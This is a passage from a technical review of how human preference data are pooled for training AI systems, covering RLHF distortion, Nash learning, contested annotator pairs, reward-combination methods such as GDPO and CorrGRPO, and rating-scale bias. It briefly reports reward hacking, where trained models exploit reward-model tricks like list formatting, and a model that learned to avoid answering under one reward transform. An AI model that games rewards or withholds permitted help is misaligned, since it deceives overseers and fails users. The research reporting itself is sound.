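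The proof uses a population whose preferences cancel out. With β at 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always choose it, and the majority choose almost at random, with a slight lean towards the other answer. These effects cancel, so each answer beats every other half the time. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025, about 2.5 times the 0.010 average for each of the others. But nobody can tell from the comparisons which answer is special, and with many answers a guess will rarely find it.

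Nash learning from human feedback has the best worst case that any method can achieve. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix, instead of giving each answer a score. For large β, the worst case is β/2 for Nash learning and between roughly β and β²/4 for RLHF.

RLHF can do much worse when the language model must stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Annotators mostly see comparisons with answer C, which the language model almost never gives. The reward model therefore fits the comparisons with C well but misjudges A against B, the only two answers the language model is likely to give. After training, the language model gives B, although A has a far higher average utility. In such cases distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer can choose which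 answers to pair. Nash learning keeps the same bound as before.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the original language model tends to give. If the compared answers come from the original model, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards grows only in proportion to β, as with Nash learning, though perhaps with a larger constant. A developer can therefore avoid the worst cases by controlling which answers annotators compare.

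Public leaderboards may have the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list. They also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, since the ranking depends on which models people compare. These are worst-case results and don't show that any actual leaderboard is wrong.

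### What distortion takes for granted

Distortion measures how much average utility a method loses, but it does not establish that average utility is meaningful. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 gives everyone a common zero, which is necessary for a meaningful ratio. If we added 1 to every utility in the example with the special answer, nobody's choices would change, but the ratio between the averages would fall from 2.5 to about 1.01.

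Giving everyone the same β also assumes a common unit, because careless choices can look like indifference. The 97.5% majority choose their favourites over the special answer only 51% of the time, so the model assigns them a very weak preference. But they might care as much as the minority and choose carelessly, with a β 100 times lower. Their favourites would then be worth 1 to them instead of 0.01, and the special answer would be the worst choice, with an average value 39 times lower than the others'.

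Gölz and colleagues don't require everyone's utilities to span the whole range, so they assume less than methods that normalise each person's scores. But then β alone determines how much we can infer about each person's utility from their choices. The results are therefore most useful to someone who already accepts choice noise as a common unit and wants to know how much can still go wrong.

### Guarantees for groups

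A method that does well on average across the whole population can still serve some groups badly. If half of all users want one answer and half want another, any single mix of the two gives them half of the possible utility on average. A system that knows which group each user belongs to can give everyone their preferred answer.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to use such information. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group that the developer names in advance. A user who belongs to several groups receives a blend of those groups' mixes. Each user makes one comparison, which updates the mixes for all of that user's groups.

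With enough data, the method matches the unavoidable distortion factor from Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of answers for that group. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the smallest group gets smaller. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the system is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

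Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They rescaled the ratings, treated them as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person from them. The six groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working from home. The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst, averaged over repeated runs.

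| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Choosing a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that ignored groups raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups, so random choice did better on this measure. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with groupwise learning, 1.36 with Nash learning, and 1.74 with random choice, which did badly partly because two of the explanations were wrong.

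In these main tests, simulated people always chose the item they had rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite in that case, so the good results do not follow from the theorem. Results remained good with some noise in the choices. With β at 4, the coffee study's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at a sample of the data, so arbitrary groups might benefit less.

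The coffee figures also depend on a rating point meaning the same thing to everyone. A group that habitually gives more extreme ratings counts for more in the averages for the whole population and for any other group its members belong to.

### Contested pairs

How much this matters in practice depends on how often annotators have different preferences rather than make mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which they had slight preferences or none.

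The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. Answer length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts were a factor in about a fifth of each sample. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most disagreement therefore seems to reflect differences in what people want, although the researchers had to infer the reasons from the text.

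A Bradley–Terry model should give nearly equal scores to two answers that split annotators evenly. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models instead favour one answer about as decisively as when annotators agree. One of their models predicted HelpSteer2's ratings on its five-point scale. The average gap between the two answers' predicted scores was 1.57 points for pairs where annotators agreed and 1.34 for pairs where some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. For pairs that most annotators considered tied, the gap was 0.86.

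This happens partly because developers often train on the majority's choice, so a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote. But the problem remained when the researchers trained on every annotator's judgement. A reward model scores new answers from their text alone, and it may not learn to recognise when people will disagree. A language model trained on such scores is rewarded as much for choosing a side on a contested question as for giving an answer that everybody prefers.

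One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to do this using all the annotators' judgements. These models scored 0.16 higher at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier tried a similar method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model was not given the criterion used for each pair. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving one. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict a range of scores and ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that range, the share fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking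 answers by their lowest plausible scores favours those that nobody strongly dislikes, which is a different goal from maximising average utility.

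## Combining scores across datasets and reward models

Developers often train one reward model on several datasets, or train a separate reward model for each trait they care about and add up the scores. Both practices raise the same problem as pooling scores from different annotators. A response scored 4 in one dataset may be better than a response scored 4 in another, and a one-point increase from one reward model may reflect a larger improvement than a one-point increase from another.

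### How the range of quality shifts ratings

Even the same people would rate an item differently in different studies. The question may differ. For example, in the 13 collections of speech ratings used in *AlignNet* (Pieper and Voran, 2024), listeners judged "naturalness", "acceptability", "overall quality" or "speech quality". The scale may have five points or a hundred. The other items also matter because people tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, however good or bad the items are, which is called range-equalising bias.

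Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the bias by repeating a listening test with fewer and fewer systems. In the original test, 304 listeners rated speech from 187 sources, mostly synthesisers, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). New groups of listeners rated only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11.

In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, although five of the 11 were recordings of real people. One system's average fell by 1.28 points. The largest falls in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11 points, and no system's average rose by more than 0.15. Some averages would have fallen by chance, because the researchers had picked the systems for their high original scores. But each original average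 came from 304 ratings, so chance can explain only a small part of a one-point fall.

The narrower test also magnified differences. Of the 55 pairs formed by the top 11 systems, two differed significantly in the original test and 25 in the new one. A one-point gap may therefore represent a smaller difference in quality in a study of similar systems than in a broad study. In the terms used for annotators, the range of items changes both offset and stretch.

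Comparing average scores between studies can be misleading. The speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 averaged 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Listeners, texts and training data also differed, so range-equalising bias may explain only part of the decline. Similarly, a developer who rates last year's language models in one study and this year's in another could get equal averages for models of very different quality.

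Fixed reference samples do not fully solve the problem. In an experiment Cooper and Yamagishi describe, every test included the same reference samples, but listeners' scores still changed with the mix of good and bad samples in the test.

### What z-scoring each dataset assumes

Converting each dataset's ratings to z-scores assumes that the datasets contain items of similar quality, as they would if a researcher had divided one pool of items among them at random. If one dataset has better items, the same system gets a lower z-score there, just as a translation did in a batch of good translations.

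In Cooper and Yamagishi's tests, z-scores would set both the average of all 187 systems and the average of the best 11 to 0. But listeners who heard only the best 11 still gave more high ratings than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality, which z-scores would remove.

### Aligning datasets

A safer method is to include some of the same items in every study and use their ratings to estimate each study's offset and stretch. Many speech researchers used to do this with the modulated noise reference unit, a standard way of adding an adjustable amount of noise to a recording. Pieper and Voran report that the practice is now uncommon, probably because the noise sounds unlike the faults of modern systems.

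When datasets share no items, researchers can use a model that predicts quality from the recording itself to put the scores on a common scale. Voran's 2002 "iterated nested least-squares" algorithm alternates between improving the predictor and refitting the function that converts each dataset's scores to that scale. A 2021 method for image and speech quality, called bias-aware loss, does the same with a neural network, using least squares to re-estimate each dataset's offset and stretch after every pass through the training data. PEBS similarly used a reward model's scores to compare annotators who had rated few items in common.

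AlignNet jointly learns quality scores and their conversions to each dataset's rating scale. One neural network takes a recording and produces a score on the common scale. A second, tiny network takes that score and the name of the dataset, and predicts the rating that listeners in that study would give. One dataset serves as the reference, and the second network must leave scores for that dataset unchanged. The first network trains on the reference dataset alone before the other datasets are added. It then stays fixed for one pass while the second network learns the conversions.

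The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, across all the datasets in each of two tests.

| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets pooled without alignment | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Bias-aware loss | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| One dataset first, then all of them | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| One dataset first, then all of them with AlignNet | 0.87 | 0.94 |

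Most of the improvement came from starting with a single dataset, which involves no alignment. On the larger datasets, AlignNet's conversions did not improve the overall correlation.

AlignNet improved predictions within individual datasets, as well as the overall correlation, which a method can raise just by learning each dataset's average rating. Compared with simple pooling, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.81 for a set of synthesised readings from novels and from 0.80 to 0.92 for a Chinese-language dataset. Shifting and stretching a dataset's scores cannot change the correlation within it, so the first network must have become better at judging speech.

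This does not prove that the common scale is correct. Suppose one dataset contains only noisy phone calls and another only synthetic voices. The first network can tell them apart by sound, so it could treat a difference in how the two studies used the rating scale as a difference in quality and still predict each study's ratings accurately.

Training only on comparisons within each dataset avoids the need to align the datasets' scales. If both answers in a pair come from the same dataset, its offset cancels, and its stretch has no effect because the label shows only which answer won. (How consistently each dataset's annotators choose can still affect the unit.) But the label omits the size of the difference. Converting ratings into pairs gives answers rated 1 and 5 the same label as answers rated 2 and 3, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective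 Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

Their reward model, ArmoRM, uses ratings and comparisons for different purposes. It first learns from eight datasets to predict 19 kinds of rating, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, and keeps each prediction separate. A small network then weights each prediction according to the prompt. Safety might count heavily for a prompt about explosives and hardly at all for a maths problem. The researchers trained this network on comparisons from ten datasets. The 19 scales don't have to match, because people's choices between answers determine how much a point on each scale counts.

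ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model it builds on scored 83.6. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the way it combines scales may not account for the whole gain.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Datasets usually contain either ratings or comparisons, so it is hard to tell which are more useful for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* on pairs of answers that had both. Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

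Helpfulness ratings and direct comparisons mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. But annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The comparisons therefore captured differences too small to show on the five-point scale.

The researchers trained several reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench.

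| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

In the weighted versions, a pair with a "much better" answer counted three times as much as a pair with a "slightly better" one. These weights assume that the three levels of preference are evenly spaced and mean the same thing to everyone. Even so, they made the comparisons almost as effective as the ratings. The researchers concluded that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it.

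If RewardBench's 2,985 tasks all counted equally, a lead of 0.3 points would be about nine tasks, and the combined model's lead of 0.7 points over ratings alone would be about 20. Taking the changes from the second stage of training further in the same direction raised the combined model's score to 94.1. The training data excluded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, so the test provides little evidence about contested pairs.

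Combining the data produced scores that ranked answers better but were harder to interpret. The model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant "perfectly helpful". The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be compared only with scores for other answers to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend rating-based models for discarding answers below a fixed standard, and Bradley–Terry models for RLHF.

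### Adding the scores of different reward models

Suppose one reward model scores answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. One answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0.9. If we add the scores, the first answer has the higher total, 2 to 1.9, because its high helpfulness score makes up for its poor harmlessness score.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose transforming the scores before adding them. For each prompt and each quality, they choose a reference answer and define an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. If r is the answer's score and r₀ is the reference answer's score, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance of this at σ(r − r₀). The transformed reward is the logarithm of that chance:

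transformed reward = ln σ(r − r₀)

Adding the logarithms of two chances gives the logarithm of their product. So if judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for any given answer, the total is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good in both respects. The table shows the result when both reference answers score 0.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5 and −3 | 1 and 0.9 |
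| Raw total | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chance of being good on each quality | 99.3% and 4.7% | 73.1% and 71.1% |
| Chance of being good on both | 4.7% | 52.0% |
| Transformed total | −3.06 | −0.65 |

The second answer now wins. A transformed reward can never exceed 0, so extra helpfulness cannot make up for a serious lack of harmlessness.

The transform also reduces the incentive to improve answers that are already good. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. In a typical calculation, training on raw scores makes the language model favour the second answer by an extra factor of 10, while training on transformed scores reduces that factor to 1.01. People would barely notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model may not measure it reliably.

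Comparing each answer with a reference for the same prompt removes the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores. But the choice of reference also affects how much each quality counts. If the harmlessness reference scored −5 instead of 0, both answers would be likely to beat it. The first answer's total would be −0.13 and the second's −0.32, so the first would win again. Doubling all of a reward model's scores would also change every chance in the table, so the method relies on choice noise as a common unit across reward models.

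For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the original language model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of those answers' scores. When training for both qualities, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because the task was harder and training was therefore less likely to reach the reference too early.

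They tested the method with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model and a bigger version of PaLM 2 judged the results. When the language model was trained for one quality at a time, transformed scores gave better results than raw ones, however far the model had drifted from its starting point. Models trained on transformed scores also relied less on tricks that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a doctor or lawyer.

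To assess helpfulness and harmlessness together, the researchers counted how often an answer beat the original model's median score on both. The transform clearly outperformed the best weighted sum of raw scores they tried. This measure favours the transform, which is designed to reward answers that are good in both respects. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness might judge the results differently.

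### Penalising low scores more heavily

Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, build a transform on this assumption. It uses a threshold τ for an acceptable score. With the settings that worked best in their tests,

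transformed reward = ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and 2 × (r − τ) otherwise

The researchers set τ to 0 and applied the transform only to harmlessness. In the example, the first answer would score 5 − 6 = −1 and the second 1 + ln(1.9) = 1.64, so the second would again score higher. Unlike the log-sigmoid transform, this one has no upper limit, and it doubles the penalty for scores below the threshold.

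The researchers trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on the transformed scores and another on a plain sum. A larger language model compared their answers and, excluding ties, rated the first model's answer more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the heavier penalty. When the researchers removed the logarithm but kept the penalty, the harmlessness figure fell to 65% but the helpfulness figure rose to 60%. When they removed the penalty but kept the logarithm, the model often avoided answering, and the helpfulness figure fell to 7%. The plain sum gave both qualities equal weight, so the comparison doesn't show whether a sum that gave harmlessness more weight would have worked as well.

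In a 2026 version of the paper, the researchers argue that a single threshold is more principled and easier to scale than a separate reference for each prompt. But Bradley–Terry scores have a different arbitrary zero for each prompt, so a score of 0 may be acceptable on one prompt and poor on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that their transform did worse than raw scores when they used a fixed reference of 0. The two methods have different curves and were tested on different models, so these results don't show which kind of threshold is better.

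### Normalising each reward during training

Another approach rescales the scores during training, using the answers the language model has just written. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to each prompt and converts each answer's reward to a z-score within that group. This z-score, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely.

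When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises again over the whole batch of prompts so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards.

Suppose a correct answer scores 3 and a wrong one −3, and the right format adds 1 point. The table shows the advantages for a group of four answers, before the step that normalises the whole batch.

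| Answer | Correctness | Format | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, right format | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

Correctness makes six times as much difference as format when the rewards are added before normalising, but the two count equally when each reward is normalised first. Equal weighting helps if correctness dominated only because of its units. However, a correct answer in the wrong format then ties with a wrong answer in the right format, so a developer who wants correctness to count for more must add a weight. Normalising each reward model's scores is the same choice as giving every annotator's scores equal spread.

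Liu, Dong and colleagues object mainly that adding rewards before normalizing them hides differences between groups. Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, because it divides by a spread that is twice as large. GDPO gives a stronger signal in that case, with advantages of −1.41 and 1.41.

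GDPO does not recover every difference that GRPO misses. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's z-scores for the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also sum to zero for each answer, although Liu, Dong and colleagues offer this as a case in which GDPO preserves the difference.

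### Effects on trained models

In a test of calling external tools, correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1. Over five runs, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and put 80.7% of its answers in the right format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, none of the model's answers were in the right format.

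In a second test, models had to solve maths problems in no more than 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). Before training, the smallest model had an accuracy of 29.8% on questions from AIME, an American maths competition, but 91.5% of its answers went over the limit. After GRPO, its accuracy was 23.1% and 10.8% of its answers were over the limit. After GDPO, the figures were 29.4% and 6.5%. GDPO therefore shortened the model's answers with little loss of accuracy, but did not make it better at AIME problems.

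Equal spread did not make the two goals equally important. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and the models learned to do it within about 100 steps, though accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger model went over the length limit. Rewarding short answers only if they were correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

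Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about scale. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed using the variance of each reward to give all rewards equal influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains language models with one reward for agreement among a model's own answers and another for its confidence, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. When the rewards were added before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on training as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell.

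*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies GDPO to an image generator, combining a Bradley–Terry reward for human preference with a yes-or-no checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse. Training on both raised the prompt-match score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. This shows that using both rewards helps, but not how much of the gain came from normalising them separately.

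### Limits of separate normalisation

In a later comparison, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026, *CorrGRPO*) found a smaller advantage for GDPO. They trained code-writing models with seven rewards, including whether the program ran, whether it passed every test and how fast it was. The table shows the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
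|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly beat GRPO only with the largest model. All seven rewards ranged from 0 to 1 before weighting, so differences in scale may have been less of a problem than in the tool-calling test.

CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' own method, adds up the raw rewards and divides by a number based on the correlations between them:

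advantage = (total reward − group average) / √(sum of all correlations)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. The denominator is √3, or about 1.7, for three unrelated rewards and 3 for three that always rise and fall together, so the model makes smaller updates when the rewards repeat the same information. In GRPO, a reward with a large scale can dominate the denominator. In one of the paper's examples, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the total.

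CorrGRPO uses the same denominator for every answer to a prompt, so it keeps the developer's chosen trade-off between rewards. GDPO changes that trade-off from prompt to prompt, depending on how much each reward varies among the answers. But CorrGRPO's advantages still depend on the rewards' units. Multiplying every reward by 10 would make its advantages ten times larger, whereas GRPO's would stay the same.

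Dividing by a small spread is a problem here too, as it was with annotators who gave almost everything the same rating. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. If the variance falls to a quarter and nothing else changes, the minimum noise in the update quadruples. GDPO divides each reward by its own spread, so one reward with little variation could add noise even when the total reward varies widely.

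GDPO's final step, normalising over the batch, can also enlarge updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts each reward's weight for saturation and reduces to GDPO without that adjustment. The paper's analysis implies that with a single reward, if scores differ among the answers to only a quarter of the prompts, GDPO's advantages on those prompts are twice as large as GRPO's.

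A more radical option is to ignore the size of rewards and use only the order of the answers in each group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, GOPO, and justifies it by arguing that only the order of reward models' scores is trustworthy, because the models learn from comparisons. However, gaps between Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people prefer one answer to another, although a reward model may estimate those gaps badly for unfamiliar answers. Ranking avoids dividing by a small spread but, like rank-based normalisation of annotators' ratings, it places nearly tied answers a full rank apart.

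## Whether a wide spread shows strong preference

Suppose Eva rates output A at 100 and output B at 0, while Finn and Gita each rate A at 40 and B at 60. A has the higher average, 60 to 40. Eva may care more about the choice than the other two do, or she may just tend to use the whole slider. The main approaches to pooling scores differ largely in how they treat unequal spreads like these.

Both explanations fit the ratings exactly. In the first table, all three people care equally and differ only in how they use the slider. Each rating equals the utility times the stretch, plus the offset.

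| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Offset | Stretch | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Finn and Gita, each | 0 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 60 |

B is the better choice here, with a total utility of 20 to A's 10. In the second table, everyone uses the slider the same way, but Eva cares five times as much as each of the others.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Offset | Stretch | Rating of A | Rating of B |
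|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Finn and Gita, each | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

Now A is better, by 18 to 12. Researchers need some other kind of evidence to determine which table is right. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because the gap between two ratings depends only on the stretch multiplied by the gap in utility. PEBS, for example, can estimate how much annotators' lines vary but not why they vary.

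### Repeated ratings

A wide spread can also come from carelessness or indecision, and asking people the same question twice helps detect this. If Eva rates A at 100 today and at 20 next week, her first rating is poor evidence of either a habit or a strong preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in PRISM and in the harm ratings of PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 44 pairs of ratings in which one person gave the same model's identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

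The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers selected the pairs for their large gaps, so the 44 cases do not show how common inconsistency is.

In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar answers in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the figure was 55% of about 44,000 pairs. The larger set probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which people may have had good reason to rate differently.

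PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

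inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. They calculated a ratio only if the annotator had rated at least five prompts in the theme. Each random set had as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 0 means the annotator rates prompts in the theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

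The ratio of the two variances does not depend on how widely an annotator spreads their ratings. If Eva doubled all the gaps between her ratings, both variances would quadruple and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio can therefore help identify erratic annotators however much of the slider they use, but it cannot show whether a wide spread comes from habit or strong preference, since both can produce consistent ratings.

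Most annotators' average ratios were below 1. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards. But a theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them gets a higher ratio than one who rates everything in the theme 100. This may explain some of the apparent link between consistency and strictness.

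The researchers then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, using a cut-off of 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11.

Those figures are 11% and 7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. In the abstract, however, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of prompts, which is close to the sum of the two shares. The simulation did not include a random half of the annotators for comparison, so some of the flips may be borderline prompts whose labels would change with any smaller group. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering annotators this way improves reward models.

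### Payment, votes and response times

People who care more about something should be willing to give up more for it. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) used this idea to test survey questions. They randomly assigned Americans to one of three formats: ordinary agree–disagree scales, the same scales followed by a question about how important the issue was to them, or quadratic voting.

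In quadratic voting, each person gets a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals. One vote on a proposal costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the one before. A person who spends most of their credits on one proposal has few left for the others. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) explains that adding more points to an ordinary scale would not reveal such trade-offs.

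Cavaillé and colleagues found that both alternatives were better than ordinary scales at identifying people who cared enough about an issue to act on their opinion. A strong answer on an ordinary scale is therefore an imperfect sign of a strong preference, and adding a follow-up question about importance is an easy way to improve the measurement.

Because everyone in quadratic voting has the same budget of credits, a person's votes show how much they care about one proposal compared with the others, but not how much they care compared with other people. If everyone spends all their credits, the squares of each person's votes add up to the same total. This is close to giving everyone's ratings the same standard deviation, so someone who cares deeply about every proposal gets no more influence than someone who cares a little about each.

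*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports how much five annotators said they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Stating an amount took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. The amounts can show differences in strength between preferences that look the same in people's choices. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, but they would probably pay much more for the accurate medical advice.

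A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Part of the second model's error may come from using different units, since it was not trained on amounts. The annotators also did not have to pay the amounts they stated. Because the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, we cannot tell from the pooled data whether one annotator cared more overall than another.

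Response times can also indicate strength, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those of one annotator, and assumes only that the order of the times reflects the order of preference strengths. It does not assume that a two-second choice by Eva shows a stronger preference than a four-second choice by Finn, who may just read more slowly.

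### The same person's spread on unrelated topics

Hardly anyone has strong feelings about how dark a circle is. If Eva uses the whole slider for circles as well as for AI outputs, her wide spread is more likely to come from habit than from strong preference. In their wellbeing survey, Benjamin and colleagues found that people whose answers to the calibration questions were widely spread also tended to give widely spread answers about their own lives.

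Neutral items could therefore help separate habit from strength of preference. Eva's ratings of A and B are five times as far apart as Finn's. If her ratings of circles are twice as far apart as his, a general habit accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 2.5 could reflect stronger preferences.

If Eva also tends to use more of the slider for AI outputs in particular, that remainder is only an upper limit on the difference in how much people care. Nor does it settle the matter if people's stretches are stable over several weeks, because a stable stretch could come from consistently strong preferences or from a consistent habit of choosing extreme numbers.

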